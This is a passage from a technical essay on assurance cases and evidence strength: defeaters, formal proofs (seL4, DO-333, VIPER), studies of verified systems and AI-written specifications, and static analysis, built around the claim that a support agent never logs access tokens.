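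Suppose a reviewer challenges the step from the search to its useful claim with the defeater "A variable called `credential` can hold an access token." If the developers confirm that it can, Bloomfield and Rushby call the defeater sustained, and the company has to change the argument or the system, or openly accept the risk. The company might store every token in a special data type that prints as "[hidden]". Another reviewer then objects that the code in `vendor` could receive tokens as ordinary text. If the developers show that no token ever reaches that code, they have refuted this defeater, but they keep the exchange in the case because a later reader may have the same worry.

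An unanswered defeater makes the claim it affects unsupported, not false. The `credential` variable is a good reason to reject the company's argument, but it does not prove that any token is in a log. A false sub-claim also removes support from its parent without disproving it, since the parent might be true for some other reason. The tools mark each claim as true, false or unsupported, and show which claims further up the case each unanswered defeater affects.

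Some authors take this further and argue entirely by elimination. They list the ways a system could be unsafe and refute each one, rather than arguing directly that it is safe. This encourages scepticism, but the conclusion still depends on the list being complete.

Bloomfield and Rushby would rather judge how systematically people searched for defeaters than count how many they answered. They compare defeaters to hazards, and nobody judges a hazard analysis by how many hazards it lists. An author could also inflate the count by writing the same trivial objection in ten ways.

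### Checking a case by machine

Honeywell, Adelard, SRI and the University of Texas at Dallas built the Clarissa tools to support this work. One part, an editor called ASCE, checks the form of a case. It reports claims with no supporting argument, missing evidence, missing side-claims and unresolved defeaters. These checks do not depend on what the claims mean.

Murugesan, Wong and colleagues (2024), in *Automating Semantic Analysis of System Assurance Cases using Goal-directed ASP*, tried to check some of the meaning too. Whoever writes the case describes each claim as an object, a property and an environment. For example, a claim about ArduCopter, open-source autopilot software for drones, has the object "ArduCopter software", the property "fit for purpose" and the environment "intended environment". The editor then translates the case into a logic program, in which claims become statements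 to prove, arguments become rules and evidence becomes facts. The reasoning engine s(CASP) tries to derive the top claim. If it fails, the user can have it derive the opposite, which produces an explanation of what went wrong.

People can add rules about the subject matter:

- Consistency rules forbid combinations such as a system that has no vulnerabilities but also has residual security risks.
- Adequacy rules list what a claim needs. In the ArduCopter case, a claim about testing under DO-178C needs evidence that the tests cover the requirements, that they passed and that they exercised the code's structure.
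- Completeness rules require every object of one type to have a property. One such rule can reveal that nobody has recorded the security assessment as complete.

For the support agent, someone could write an adequacy rule requiring any claim about the contents of logs to have evidence from an inspection of the logs. The engine would then reject G1 immediately, and in every later version of the case. But it could do this only because a person had already worked out that source code was the wrong place to look. Murugesan and colleagues tried the approach on industrial cases from aviation and nuclear power and report positive feedback from authors and evaluators, but they give no figures for errors found or time saved.

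### Whether deductive arguments are worth the effort

The GSN standard states that assurance arguments are generally inductive. The SCSC Assurance Case Working Group points out that a critic can in theory always defeat an inductive step by introducing a new fact. A critic of G1 could object that an engineer might paste a token into a log by hand, and could then find another objection. The group advises reviewers to use judgement and avoid "chasing an unattainable deductive argument".

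Graydon raised a related objection in *Formal Assurance Arguments* (2015). In most safety arguments, the writer infers that a system is safe from all hazards because a team searched adequately for hazards and dealt with those it found. The writer can make this step deductive by claiming instead that the team found all the hazards. But someone still has to infer from the quality of the search that it missed nothing, so the change would "merely relocate the unavoidable induction".

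Graydon mainly criticized the use of symbolic logic. He surveyed twenty papers that proposed making assurance arguments formal in some way, and found no substantial evidence of a benefit in any of them. He credited only Rushby with openly calling the benefit a hypothesis that needed testing. Formal notation also has drawbacks, since managers, mechanical engineers and safety assessors may be unable to read it.

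A proof checker finds faults in the form of an argument but does not detect when a word changes meaning partway through. Graydon gave a program three premises: the Desert Bank is a bank, banks are next to rivers, and a thing is next to whatever its kind is next to. The program derived that the Desert Bank, a financial institution, is next to a river. The support agent's case could contain the same mistake, because engineers use "token" both for access tokens and for the short pieces of text that a language model processes. A billing module that records only how many text tokens a customer used does not store the tokens themselves, and a careless formal argument could lead from this to the conclusion that it stores no access tokens.

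Graydon also reviewed the 45 fallacies that Greenwell and colleagues had found in three real safety arguments. They fell into seven kinds, such as using the wrong reasons and omitting key evidence, and none was strictly an error of logical form. Three arguments are a small sample, but they give little reason to expect that a proof checker would have caught the most important errors.

Much of this criticism does not apply directly to Assurance 2.0, because its claims stay in ordinary language and people judge each justification. It applies more to the logic-programming tools, where an author can still make the Desert Bank mistake by giving two different objects the same name.

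Bloomfield and Rushby answer the objection about relocation well. They argue that every inductive step contains an "anonymous doubt", since otherwise it would be deductive. Moving that doubt into a side-claim names it and lets people examine it. If the company just links the search to G1, a reviewer has to guess what is missing, but if it writes out the three side-claims about variable names, larger objects and logging statements, any programmer who has seen the `credential` variable can point to the false one. Bloomfield and Rushby also allow inductive steps where nothing better is possible, as long as the author marks the gap.

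The reply is weaker when nobody can list what might be missing. A side-claim that the team found all the hazards adds little to the original assumption. An author can also make any step deductive by adding a side-claim that the sub-claims are sufficient, which satisfies the rule without explaining anything. *Understanding* (2026), which relates Assurance 2.0 to the work of the philosopher Catherine Elgin, raises another difficulty. Engineers rely on simplified models that are useful but not literally true, which Elgin calls felicitous falsehoods, and a deductive step doesn't guarantee its conclusion if one of its premises is false. The method needs to represent these models more explicitly.

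Small doubts can also accumulate when the steps are deductive, as in the example of 20 claims each held with 95% confidence. Bloomfield and Rushby calculate similarly low figures for large arguments, but consider them too pessimistic to take literally. Barrett and colleagues, who used Assurance 2.0 for their cyber misuse argument, note that the method's numbers for higher claims are suitable only for comparisons. People therefore still have to judge whether a case is indefeasible.

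Both sides accept that some doubt will remain. They disagree about whether stating that doubt in side-claims helps people find enough more errors to justify the work, and an experiment could settle that. Graydon proposed several experiments on symbolic arguments. One would measure how quickly and how well readers from different professions understood a formal argument compared with an informal version. Another would measure how closely assessors agreed on whether the evidence was sufficient.

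To test deductive steps, researchers could take several sound cases, plant known flaws in them, and write each case in two ordinary-language versions that cite the same evidence, with explicit side-claims in only one. They would randomly assign each reviewer one version, give all reviewers equal time, and count the planted flaws they found, their false alarms and the bad cases they approved. They should also tell half the reviewers of each version to search for defeaters, to distinguish the effect of the deductive steps from that of the search for doubts, which a GSN author could adopt without changing anything else. The researchers should also record how long each version took to write. If side-claims helped reviewers find a few more flaws but doubled the authors' work, they might be worthwhile for a reactor but not for a support agent.

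## Requiring proof: what a formal proof covers and what it assumes

Testing would force the company to replace the word "never" in G1 with a maximum leak rate, but with a formal proof it could keep the word. A proof covers every input and every state in a model of the program, rather than a single run, so it includes conversations that no tester would think to try. The company would not have to ask whether its test conversations resemble real ones or whether the runs were independent, because a proof does not rely on sampling.

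This matters more for software than for most machines, because a tiny difference in input can completely change what a program does. Someone who drives a car for an hour can guess how it will handle a steep hill. Paulson (2025), in *The philosophical problem of induction, and the problem of Fetzer*, compares a computer system to a car that drives beautifully but might explode if exactly 26 leaves blew underneath it, a fault that no test drive would reveal.

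Proof also catches flawed programs that pass their tests, because a correct proof of the right property rules out misbehavior on every input. *SWE-Proof* (Ma, Mikek and colleagues, 2026) built formal specifications for the 500 software issues in SWE-bench Verified and evaluated Claude Opus 4.8 on them. About a quarter of the patches that passed every hidden test were still flawed.

### The parts of a proof about software

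A proof about software establishes a conditional statement:

if assumptions A₁, …, Aₙ hold, then for every input x, M(x) satisfies S

M is a mathematical model of the program, and S is the specification. The table shows what each part would be for the support agent.

| Part | What it is | For the support agent |
|---|---|---|
| Specification | A precise statement of the property | A formula about tokens and logs |
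| Program model | A mathematical description of what the code does | The meaning of each statement in `src` and `vendor` |
| Environment model | Assumptions about everything the program interacts with | How the logging library, the operating system and other services behave |
| Theorem | The claim that the program model meets the specification under those assumptions | The agent's code never produces a log that breaks the formula |
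| Proof | The steps that lead to the theorem | Written by an engineer, an automated solver or an AI system |
| Proof checker | A program that confirms that each step follows the rules of a logic | Isabelle, Lean or Coq |

The trusted computing base is everything that must be right for the theorem to apply to the real system. It includes the specification, the proof tools, the compiler, the libraries, the operating system and the hardware. It doesn't include the author of the proof, because the checker rejects any step that breaks the rules, whether a professor or a language model wrote it.

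### Two specifications of the same leak

The company could formalise G1 in two ways. Let t be a token, let x be everything else that affects a run (the customer's messages, replies from other services, the language model's random choices), and let L(t, x) be the resulting log. The first specification requires that the token's text never appears in the log:

for all t and x, t is not a substring of L(t, x)

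Suppose the agent writes one line to the log in each session, and that line contains the token in Base64, a common encoding that represents data as letters, digits and a few symbols. Every token at this company begins with "tok_", and neither standard Base64 nor the rest of the line contains an underscore. The token's text therefore cannot appear in the log, and a checker would correctly accept a short proof of this. But anyone who reads the log can quickly decode the Base64 and recover the token.

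The second specification is noninterference. Any two runs that differ only in the token must produce the same log:

for all t₁, t₂ and x, L(t₁, x) = L(t₂, x)

| Run | Token | Log line |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | `tok_A1` | `login ok, ref=dG9rX0Ex` |
| 2 | `tok_B2` | `login ok, ref=dG9rX0Iy` |

Only the token changed between these runs, and the log changed with it, so the agent violates noninterference. Logging the token backwards or logging only its last four characters would also violate noninterference, so whoever writes the specification does not have to think of every encoding in advance.

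Noninterference rejects an agent that logs the token's length, if lengths vary, even though nobody could sign in with a length, so engineers have to write an exception for what the log may reveal. It also misses a leak that the first specification catches. If a customer pastes their own token into the chat and the agent logs the message, G1 is false, but the two logs are identical because the message is part of x, which is the same in both runs. For the same reason, noninterference would miss a token repeated in an error message from another service. The company would need both specifications, because a correct proof of either one alone could leave G1 false.

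Noninterference can make the language model easier to handle in a proof. Nobody knows how to prove much about what a large model will write, but the company could design the agent so that ordinary code attaches the token to outgoing requests and the model never receives it. The proof can then allow the model to write anything based on its other inputs, and the log still won't depend on the token.

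### What the seL4 proofs establish

seL4 is an operating-system kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and keeps programs apart. Its developers have proved three main kinds of property, which seL4 lists on its website. Functional correctness means that the C code behaves exactly as the specification describes. Binary correctness extends this to the machine code that the processor runs. The security proofs show that a program cannot change another's data, obstruct its access to resources or learn its information without authorisation. The confidentiality part resembles noninterference, since it concerns what one program can learn about another.

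The seL4 kernel has about 10,000 lines of verified code. The seL4 project reports that nobody has found a functional correctness defect in them since the team finished that proof in 2009, despite constant testing and more than a decade of use. The project is describing its own product, but it also reports that even verified configurations had small defects in every class of code or assumption outside the proof, including the boot code and assumptions about hardware and compilers.

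seL4's *What the Proofs Assume* publishes the full list of assumptions. The main ones are:

- About 340 lines of assembly code on ARM processors, with a similar amount on others, are correct.
- About 1,200 lines of boot code load the kernel and leave it in a consistent starting state.
- The hardware works as the formal model predicts, and the kernel manages caches and address translation correctly.
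- Devices that can write to memory without going through the processor are absent or well behaved.
- The developers identified by hand all the conditions under which virtual memory behaves normally for the kernel itself.
- For confidentiality only, the hardware model includes every channel through which information could escape. The developers know that this is false, because the proof doesn't cover timing.

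Where binary verification is available, users no longer have to trust the compiler, but they still have to trust the logic and the proof checker. According to seL4, these are much less likely to fail than the assumptions above. Isabelle, which checks the proofs down to the C code, has only a small core that must be correct, and a separate program can recheck its proofs.

Not every configuration of seL4 has these proofs. Andronick warns in *What's verified, what's not, and what does it mean?* that a downloaded copy of seL4 is not necessarily verified. A safety case that cites the proofs must therefore name the processor and the settings, just as the record for Sn1 names a commit.

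The developers also continue to run hundreds of tests for every code change, including some that exercise verified code. The tests check whether the kernel does what the developers wanted, since a proof can only show that it does what they specified.

### Formal analysis in place of tests in aviation

DO-333, the formal methods supplement to DO-178C, allows aircraft manufacturers to replace some tests with formal analysis. Moy and Ledinot (2013), in *Testing or Formal Verification*, describe how. A manufacturer that tests its software must also measure structural coverage, for example with MC/DC, to reveal weak tests, missing requirements or code that serves no purpose. A proof doesn't run the code, so DO-333 substitutes four activities:

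- **Cover.** Show that there is enough evidence for every requirement, and justify every assumption behind the formal analysis.
- **Complete.** Show that the requirements specify an output for every input condition, and the input conditions for every output.
- **Dataflow.** Show that no output depends on an input that should not affect it.
- **Extraneous.** Find any code that no requirement calls for, through review or another method that is not formal.

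The dataflow activity would be directly useful for the support agent, because the token is an input that should not affect the log, which is an output.

Airbus engineers used a method called unit proof for parts of the software on the A400M, A380 and A350. An engineer writes the requirements for each C function as conditions on its inputs and outputs. The code is produced in a separate step, and a tool then tries to prove that it meets the conditions. Because the proof is about source code, Airbus also analyses the compiler's output to confirm that the proved property still holds. The higher-level requirements remain in ordinary language, so engineers still test the integrated software. Moy and Ledinot report that unit proof took less effort overall than unit testing, mainly because engineers could easily repeat it after changes.

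In an experiment, Dassault Aviation proved that abnormal inputs could not break the internal assumptions of flight control software. One automatic technique proved about 85% of these properties. Engineers had previously justified them by hand because testing them was costly and inconclusive, so the proofs strengthened a human analysis but did not replace any tests.

Both companies could connect a proof to a standard that specified what else they had to show. Moy and Ledinot acknowledge that DO-333 still leaves one gap, because no formal method can detect every missing requirement. Rushby notes that the top claim in a software case is usually correctness with respect to the system's requirements, while the top claim in a system case is safety. A proof about the software supports the safety claim only if the requirements are right.

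### VIPER

In the 1980s a team at the Royal Signals and Radar Establishment, a British defence laboratory, designed the VIPER microprocessor for systems whose failure could kill people. MacKenzie, in *Knowing Machines*, tells its history. The team wanted to prove the design correct through a chain of four descriptions, from abstract to concrete:

| Level | Description | Link to a higher level by 1989 |
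|---|---|---|
| A | What each instruction should do | None needed |
| B | The steps that carry out an instruction | Machine-checked proof that B implements A |
| C | The chip's main components and their connections | Unfinished proof that C implements A |
| D | Logic gates | Simulation and case-by-case checks against C |

In a paper at the end of 1986, the team said that formal methods had proved the VIPER chip's gate-level design correct, but also made clear that part of the chain of proof was unfinished. Companies were soon selling the chip and its software, and the technical press announced that mathematics had ruled out design faults.

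Avra Cohn, at the University of Cambridge, did the machine-checked work. The proof that B implements A took six person-months and more than a million inference steps. Cohn reached over seven million steps on C before stopping in 1988. Bishop Brock and Warren Hunt then reviewed VIPER for NASA and concluded that it had been "intensively simulated and informally checked" but not formally verified.

Even the finished proof covered less than a customer might expect. Cohn explained in *The Notion of Proof in Hardware Verification* (1989) that levels A and B use the same formula for the arithmetic unit, so the proof did not cover whether the chip could add. Level A also did not describe what happens when an operator resets the chip.

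Charter Technologies, a small firm that had licensed VIPER technology, sued the Ministry of Defence in the High Court in January 1991, alleging among other things that the claim of proof was a misrepresentation. Charter went into liquidation before the trial, so no court ruled on what counts as a proof. Nobody had found a bug in the chips, and MacKenzie gives other reasons for their poor sales, including that they were too slow and simple for many uses.

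The dispute could have been much smaller if the sellers had written an evidence assertion, such as "a machine-checked proof shows that level B implements level A". That was true, and a customer could have asked what it left out, whereas "VIPER is formally verified" was false or at best contested. Some defenders replied that most mathematicians don't write fully formal proofs either. That is a fair point about the word "proof", but a buyer still needs to know which links somebody has checked, and how.

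### Whether a proof can apply to a physical machine

In *Program verification* (1988), the philosopher James Fetzer argued that a completely reliable method of guaranteeing a program's performance is impossible even in theory. In his view, people use "program" to mean both an algorithm and a program on a computer. Deduction can establish facts about an algorithm because it is a logical structure, but it cannot guarantee what a program on a computer will do, because that program is part of a physical process.

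Cohn drew a similar boundary from practical experience and added a second one. A proof can cover only written descriptions of the chip and of the designers' intentions, not the chip or the intentions themselves. Both kinds of description contained errors in the VIPER work. Cohn found minor errors in levels A and B that the designers had not intended and that the chips did not have. Cohn also swapped two line names when translating the diagram of level C into logic, deduced plausible results from the faulty version, and noticed the mistake only later, by chance.

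Paulson replies that Fetzer's argument works only against someone who thinks verification makes all testing unnecessary. Physicists also prove theorems about simplified models, and they use those theorems to predict eclipses. This reply seems right for safety cases, which don't require certainty. But Fetzer's distinction still means that a safety case needs evidence from observation that the machine behaves like the model.

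### Where verified systems fail

*An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems* (Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues, 2017) reports 16 bugs in three research prototypes with machine-checked proofs: IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. Each prototype keeps copies of data on several servers and has to keep them consistent when servers crash or messages go missing. The researchers spent more than eight months reading the code and documentation, disrupting the network and file system during tests, and checking whether a bug in one system also existed in the others.

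| Where the bugs lay | Number | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Code connecting the verified part to the network and disk | 11 | A server crashed when a request arrived in two pieces |
| Specification | 2 | A check meant to detect inconsistent data was always true |
| Verification tools | 3 | A build tool accepted every program if the prover crashed |
| Verified protocols | 0 | None |

The build tool had a bug that let it treat an unfinished verification as a pass. It read only the verifier's first message, which reported no errors, and missed the second, which reported that the prover had crashed. It would then build even a program containing a false assertion. The IronFleet package also included mismatched libraries that made the prover crash.

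A specification bug in IronFleet resembles the Base64 example. IronFleet's code ignored duplicate requests, as most users would expect, but its specification didn't require this. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines so that the program no longer ignored duplicates, and it still passed verification. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the omission and did not consider it a bug.

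Fonseca and colleagues found no protocol bugs in the verified systems, although protocols are notoriously hard to get right. One year of bug reports for four unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. The comparison is loose because the unverified systems were larger and had many more users, and the researchers warn against comparing the totals. But their explanation for the absence of protocol bugs is convincing. A verified component can violate its property only if the code has a bug and the specification or tools have a second bug that happens to hide it.

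Most of the bugs in the study were in a few hundred lines where verified code connects to the rest of the system, and the researchers' own test tools could detect 13 of the 16. For the support agent, the equivalent places to check would be the code that passes text to the logging library and the settings that determine where the library sends it.

### AI-written proofs and specifications

AI systems now write major machine-checked proofs. Scientific American reported in September 2026 that an internal OpenAI model had proved that the Navier-Stokes equations, which describe how fluids move, can produce infinite speeds, and the company had certified the proof in Lean. Lance Fortnow's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026) describes how OpenAI's AI refuted the Exponential Time Hypothesis, a long-standing assumption about how hard a basic logic problem is to solve, in October, again with a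 Lean proof.

A reader can accept such a proof without following it, but still has to check that the formal theorem is the intended one. noze's *Ten mathematical results with a Lean certificate* describes a release that lists its twelve main formal statements and the axioms behind each, so that a reader can check twelve statements instead of 249 pages. Mathematicians would probably notice an error in the formal version of a famous conjecture, because they have usually discussed the conjecture for decades. An error in the support agent's specification would be easier to miss, because the specification would be new and perhaps three people would ever read it.

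If AI makes proofs easy to produce, errors in specifications will matter more. In the extreme case, a specification places no requirements on the result. In *Verified but Vacuous*, Vempaty, Sompalle and colleagues (2026) reproduced a published method in which a language model writes programs in Dafny, a language with a built-in verifier. On one set of simple tasks, the verifier accepted 99.1% of the programs. But 94.7% of the accepted programs had no postcondition, the clause that states what the result must satisfy, and only 1.9% had one that referred to a separately defined specification.

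The verifier had correctly established, among other things, that the programs were well formed and would terminate, and the prompt had included no instruction to write a postcondition. Vempaty and colleagues blame the practice of reporting a single acceptance rate. They also caution that a postcondition can be meaningful without referring to a separate specification, so the 1.9% is not an estimate of how many programs had useful proofs. In their own system, every verified program had to include such a reference, and between 11% and 15% of the programs still failed hidden tests. A specification can be too weak. For example, a function meant to return the largest number in a list could satisfy "the result is at least zero" by always returning zero.

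An AI system can also copy a bug into the specification. In *Are LLM-Generated Formal Specifications Faithful to Their Requirements?* (2026), models wrote specifications for faulty programs. Most errors led to a failed verification, which alerts someone to the problem. But some faulty programs passed, and in more than half of these cases (about 82% for GPT-5.5) the code had misled the model, rather than the specification merely being too weak. Whoever writes the formal version of G1, like whoever writes its tests, should therefore not see the agent's code.

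Good specifications are worth this effort. When Ma and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.8 a correct formal specification, the share of issues it resolved rose from 85.0% to 95.1%. When it had to write its own, it resolved no more issues than it did without a specification. Only 56% of the specifications it wrote passed an audit, and the most common fault was that they constrained only part of the required behaviour.

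Ma and colleagues' method of checking specifications is useful beyond their benchmark. They required each specification to reject the original buggy code and, as in mutation testing, most of the deliberately broken copies of the correct code. AI auditors then tried to write incorrect programs that would pass verification. The company could do the same by giving its proof tool the agent that logs the token in Base64. If the tool accepts that agent, the specification is wrong. A specification that passes all these checks may still be wrong, and Ma and colleagues accept that nothing can guarantee that a formal specification matches an informal intention.

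### Guaranteed safe AI

Some researchers want to prove things about an AI system's effects on the world, as well as about its code. *Towards Guaranteed Safe AI* (Dalrymple, Skalse and colleagues, 2024) proposes doing this with three components. A world model describes how the system's actions affect its surroundings, and a safety specification states which effects are acceptable. A verifier then produces a proof that the system meets the specification, or a provable limit on the probability of harm, relative to the world model. Advanced AI could help write all three, and people who could check a proof would not need to trust the AI that wrote it.

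Critics doubt that anyone can supply the first two components for the harms that matter most. Andrew Dickson argued in *Limitations on Formal Verification for AI Safety* (2024) that proofs give strong guarantees about symbols, not about the physical world, and that the most worrying threats are too complex to model precisely enough. A specification of "no serious harm to people" would need a definition of harm, and the world model would have to predict how people, institutions and perhaps living organisms react to the system's actions.

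Supporters can answer that a world model may include uncertainty and err on the side of caution, and that engineers already prove useful things about aircraft from imperfect models. This answer is plausible when the harm has a narrow physical or digital definition, such as a robot entering a forbidden zone or a token reaching a log. It is much less plausible for an agent that talks to millions of people, because an error in the world model could be as dangerous as an error in the agent and much harder to notice. Under the proposal, most of the work is in writing the world model and the specification, and no proof checker can compare either with reality.

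### The side-claims a cited proof needs

Suppose the company obtains a machine-checked proof that the agent satisfies both specifications of G1. The proof can discharge G1 only if the case also supports these side-claims:

| Side-claim | Evidence the company could offer |
|---|---|
| The specification captures G1 | Independent review, and failed verification of agents with planted leaks |
| The model includes all code and every route that can write to a log | An inventory of log files, error reports and outside logging services |
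| The assumptions about the environment hold | Tests of the logging library and of error messages from other services |
| The agent in service is the one in the proof | Commit, configuration and build records, plus a check of the compiled program where necessary |
| The proof is complete and adds no unsupported axioms | The checker's output and its list of axioms |
| The proof tools reject false claims | A test with a deliberately false theorem and another with a crashed prover |

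The planted-token test is useful here too, because it runs the real agent with its real settings and so could expose a log that nobody had listed or a false assumption about the environment. A few thousand clean runs are weak evidence against rare failures inside the verified code, but the proof covers those.

If the company cannot support one of the side-claims, it can narrow the goal to match the theorem. For example, if it cannot show how an outside logging service handles error reports, it could claim only that no code in `src` or `vendor` at the stated commit passes any information about the token to a logging call. The claim about the service's logs would remain open.

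## From a text search of the code to a property of the running system

G1 is the claim that the customer-support agent never writes a customer's access token to its logs. Searching the code for the word "token" is too weak to support this claim, and few companies would pay for a formal proof about such an agent. Several checks fall between these two in strength and cost. They examine the source text, the structure of the code, or the logs themselves, and one can catch a leak that another misses.

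### Five checks on one leak

Suppose the agent looks up orders with this Python code:

```python
credential = session.access_token
headers = {"Authorization": "Bearer " + credential}
request = Request(order_url, headers)
try:
    client.send(request)
except Timeout:
    log.error("request failed: %s", request)
```

If the order service is slow to respond, the last line writes the whole request, including the token in its headers, to the error log.

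The text search passes this code. The first line contains "token" but logs nothing, and the last line logs something but doesn't contain "token".

A rule on the syntax tree is a little better. A parser turns each file into a tree that records function calls and their arguments, and the rule flags logging calls with an argument whose name contains "token". It ignores comments and fixed messages, so `log.info("token expired")` no longer causes an alarm. It also recognises a call split over several lines, which a line-by-line search can miss. But it doesn't flag the call here, because the argument is named `request`.

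Data-flow analysis tracks values, whatever the variables holding them are called. An engineer lists the sources, which are expressions that produce a token, such as `session.access_token`, and the sinks, which are calls that write to a log. The analyser marks every value that comes from a source and follows it through the program. Here it marks `credential`, then `headers`, then `request`, and reports that a marked value reaches `log.error`. A University of Wisconsin course text illustrates the difference with `popen`, a function that runs operating-system commands. A tool that reads only syntax can report that the program calls `popen`, while one that analyses what the program does can check whether the command could have come from a user. The extra analysis reduces false alarms but makes the tool slower, particularly when it must follow values from one function into another.

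The analyser also has to account for what `client.send`, a third-party function in `vendor`, does. It may keep a debugging log that includes the headers of every request. An analyser that treats unknown functions as harmless will miss this leak, while one that treats them all as leaks will flag every request the agent sends, since they all carry a token. Engineers can have the tool analyse the library too, or they can write a short model of what each library function does with its arguments, but then a pass is only as reliable as the model. Noninterference would also rule out code that logs a different message depending on the token's first character, which a tracker that follows only copies of a value will miss.

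A test with a planted token runs the real library, so it should find the leak in the library's debugging log if that log is switched on. It will miss the leak in the last line of the code above unless the order service times out during the test. A tester can cause a timeout deliberately, but only if they think to do so.

The last check is a filter on the live log, placed between the agent and the company's log storage. It removes anything in the format of a token from each line and counts the removals. It covers every real conversation, including those with timeouts. Unlike the other four checks, it also prevents the harm it detects. If it removes twelve tokens in a week, G1 may still be true, but the code has a fault that every earlier check missed.

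| Check | What a pass establishes | A fault that still passes | Side-claims needed to reach G1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Text search | No logging call it found in the searched files contains the word "token" | The code logs a variable called `credential` | The search finds every logging call; names always reveal tokens; no logged object has a token inside it; third-party code and other services log no tokens |
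| Syntax-tree rule | No logging call that the rule recognises has an argument with "token" in its name | An error report prints a whole request | The rule knows every logging function; names always reveal tokens; no logged object has a token inside it; third-party code and other services log no tokens |
| Data-flow analysis | In the analyser's model of the code, no value from a listed source reaches a listed logging call | A third-party library logs request headers, and its model leaves this out | The analysis is sound for this code; both lists are complete, including tokens that customers paste into the chat; the library models are right |
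| Planted-token test | In these runs, the planted token did not appear in the logs inspected, in any form the tester searched for | The agent leaks only when the order service times out | The runs resemble real use; the search covers every log and encoding; the live agent has the same code and settings; G1 gives a maximum leak rate that the number of runs supports |
| Live filter | Every line that went through the filter came out without a string in the token format | An error report goes straight to an outside service, or the token is in Base64 | Every log line goes through the filter; the pattern matches every form a token can take; if the filter crashes, the agent stops logging |

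Each of the five checks examines the logs more directly than the one before, but the later checks aren't better in every way. Data-flow analysis covers rare paths through the code that a test may never reach. A test covers library behaviour that nobody has modelled, and the filter covers conversations that nobody anticipated. A company that already uses data-flow analysis would probably gain more from adding the filter than from buying a second analyser, because two analysers are likely to share a wrong assumption about a library.

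The filter is also a text search, and may be no more sophisticated than the original job, but it supports G1 much better because it searches the log rather than the code.

### False alarms, missed faults and sound analysis

The search for "token" raises false alarms, reporting faults that cannot happen, and it also passes code that contains real faults. Software built around a language model constantly counts text tokens, so a harmless line that logs how many a customer used would fail the job. Programmers would soon learn to call that number `usage`. The job would then pass, but the team would be in the habit of choosing names that avoid the search.

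Flawfinder, a scanner for C and C++ programs, is a more careful version of the same idea. It splits the source into words and symbols, skips comments, looks up function names in a database of risky functions, and estimates the risk from the text of the arguments. It has no information about data types or about how values and control move through the program, so it produces many false alarms and misses many vulnerabilities. Wheeler (2017), who wrote the tool, called its lexical approach "very simplistic" in a comment headed *Flawfinder* on the news site LWN, but also noted that it is simple, easy to install, and can handle code that doesn't build. Flawfinder's messages are meant to help developers who know little about secure programming, and a list of places to check is useful to them even if many are harmless. But because the tool misses many vulnerabilities, an empty list is only weak evidence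 that the program is secure.

A sound analyser never reports that a property holds when it doesn't, as long as its assumptions are true, but it can still raise false alarms. *SATE VI Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria* (Black and Walia, 2020) gives the example of a program that reads a whole number x from a user and divides 1776 by x only if x is not zero. Suppose the analyser records the possible values of x as a single range from lowest to highest. After the check, x can be anything except zero, but a single range can't express that. To be safe, the analyser keeps the whole range, including zero, and warns about a division by zero that cannot occur. An unsound analyser might drop this warning, but it would then sometimes drop correct warnings too.

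No cleverer design can remove both kinds of error in general. Rice's theorem, published in 1953, states that no algorithm can decide for every program whether it has a given non-trivial property of behaviour. "Non-trivial" means that some programs have the property and others don't. The argument is short enough to give for token leaks:

1. Suppose a perfect checker could decide, for every program, whether it ever writes the token to a log.
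2. Take any program P, and write a new program that first runs P with all its output thrown away and then writes the token to a log.
3. The new program leaks the token if P eventually finishes, and never leaks it if P runs for ever.
4. The perfect checker would therefore reveal whether any program P finishes. Alan Turing proved in 1936 that no algorithm can do this, so the perfect checker cannot exist.

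Any automatic checker for G1 must therefore raise a false alarm, miss a leak or fail to give an answer for some programs. The theorem still allows a checker to be right about one particular agent, or about every program in a restricted style. A company that lets programmers log only fixed text and a few approved fields could use a fairly simple checker with few false alarms. The theorem also applies only to what programs do, not to their text, and a program can always check correctly whether a file contains the word "token".

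### NIST's evaluation of sound analysers

Because soundness is a strong claim for a toolmaker to make, the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) set out to test it. Its Ockham criteria, named after William of Ockham, have three parts:

1. The toolmaker claims that the tool is sound, at least in one of its modes.
2. For at least one class of fault and one test case, the tool gives a definite finding for at least 75% of the places where the fault could occur.
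3. The tool makes no incorrect findings, and a single one disqualifies it.

The 75% rule excludes tools that avoid mistakes by saying nothing. NIST did not demand 100% because Rice's theorem makes that impossible in general.

The test material was Juliet, a collection of small C programs originally developed by the US National Security Agency's Center for Assured Software. Each program has a "bad" function with a deliberate fault, and one or more "good" functions with the same code and the fault corrected. A sound analyser warns wherever it cannot exclude a fault, so the absence of a warning amounts to a claim that the code there is safe. Black and Walia therefore checked that every known faulty place had a warning, and did not count false alarms against a tool.

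Two tools satisfied the criteria. Frama-C, an open-source suite, warned about all 18,826 faulty places that NIST considered for it. Astrée, a commercial analyser, warned about all 18,954 considered for it, according to its maker, AbsInt. Black and Ribeiro (2016), in *SATE V Ockham Sound Analysis Criteria*, had already found that Frama-C satisfied an earlier version of the criteria.

These perfect scores required a lot of human judgement. The first comparison between a tool's output and the list of known faults almost always produced thousands of mismatches. Many arose because the tool and the list placed the same fault on different lines, and the evaluators wrote scripts to reconcile them. They left out the tests of `gets`, a dangerous input function, because the library supplied with Frama-C did not describe it properly. They also skipped a group of tests about how data is arranged in memory,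 because Frama-C takes the arrangement as given. Black and Walia report these exclusions and had decided beforehand to interpret the rules liberally. The result is best read as showing that the tools missed nothing within an agreed model of the C language.

In the 2020 evaluation, Black and Walia also did not calculate whether the tools met the 75% rule, since that would have required counting every place where a fault could occur. They believed Astrée would meet it because it had produced thousands of warnings. That is a weak reason, because a tool that warned about every line would produce even more.

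The tools also found mistakes in the test material. In 38 programs, the "good" code was wrong, and the list of known faults left out thousands of places where a program reads beyond the end of a buffer. In the earlier round, Frama-C's reports revealed three systematic flaws that affected 416 test cases. The known answers used to score a checker are likely to include some errors, and looking at where they disagree with a sound tool is a good way to find them.

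Someone who cites a sound analyser in a safety case also relies on claims about its settings. These have to match, for example, the size of an integer on the target computer and the way the machine rounds numbers. The term "implementation-defined", which marks choices left to the compiler, occurs almost 200 times in the C11 language standard. Black and Walia needed three or four full days of experiments, reading and advice from the toolmakers before the tools reported the errors they were interested in. Their evaluation covered faults such as buffer overflows and division by zero in very small programs, so it is not evidence that either tool would find a leaked token. Neither tool analyses Python.

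### Looking for "sorry" in a Lean proof

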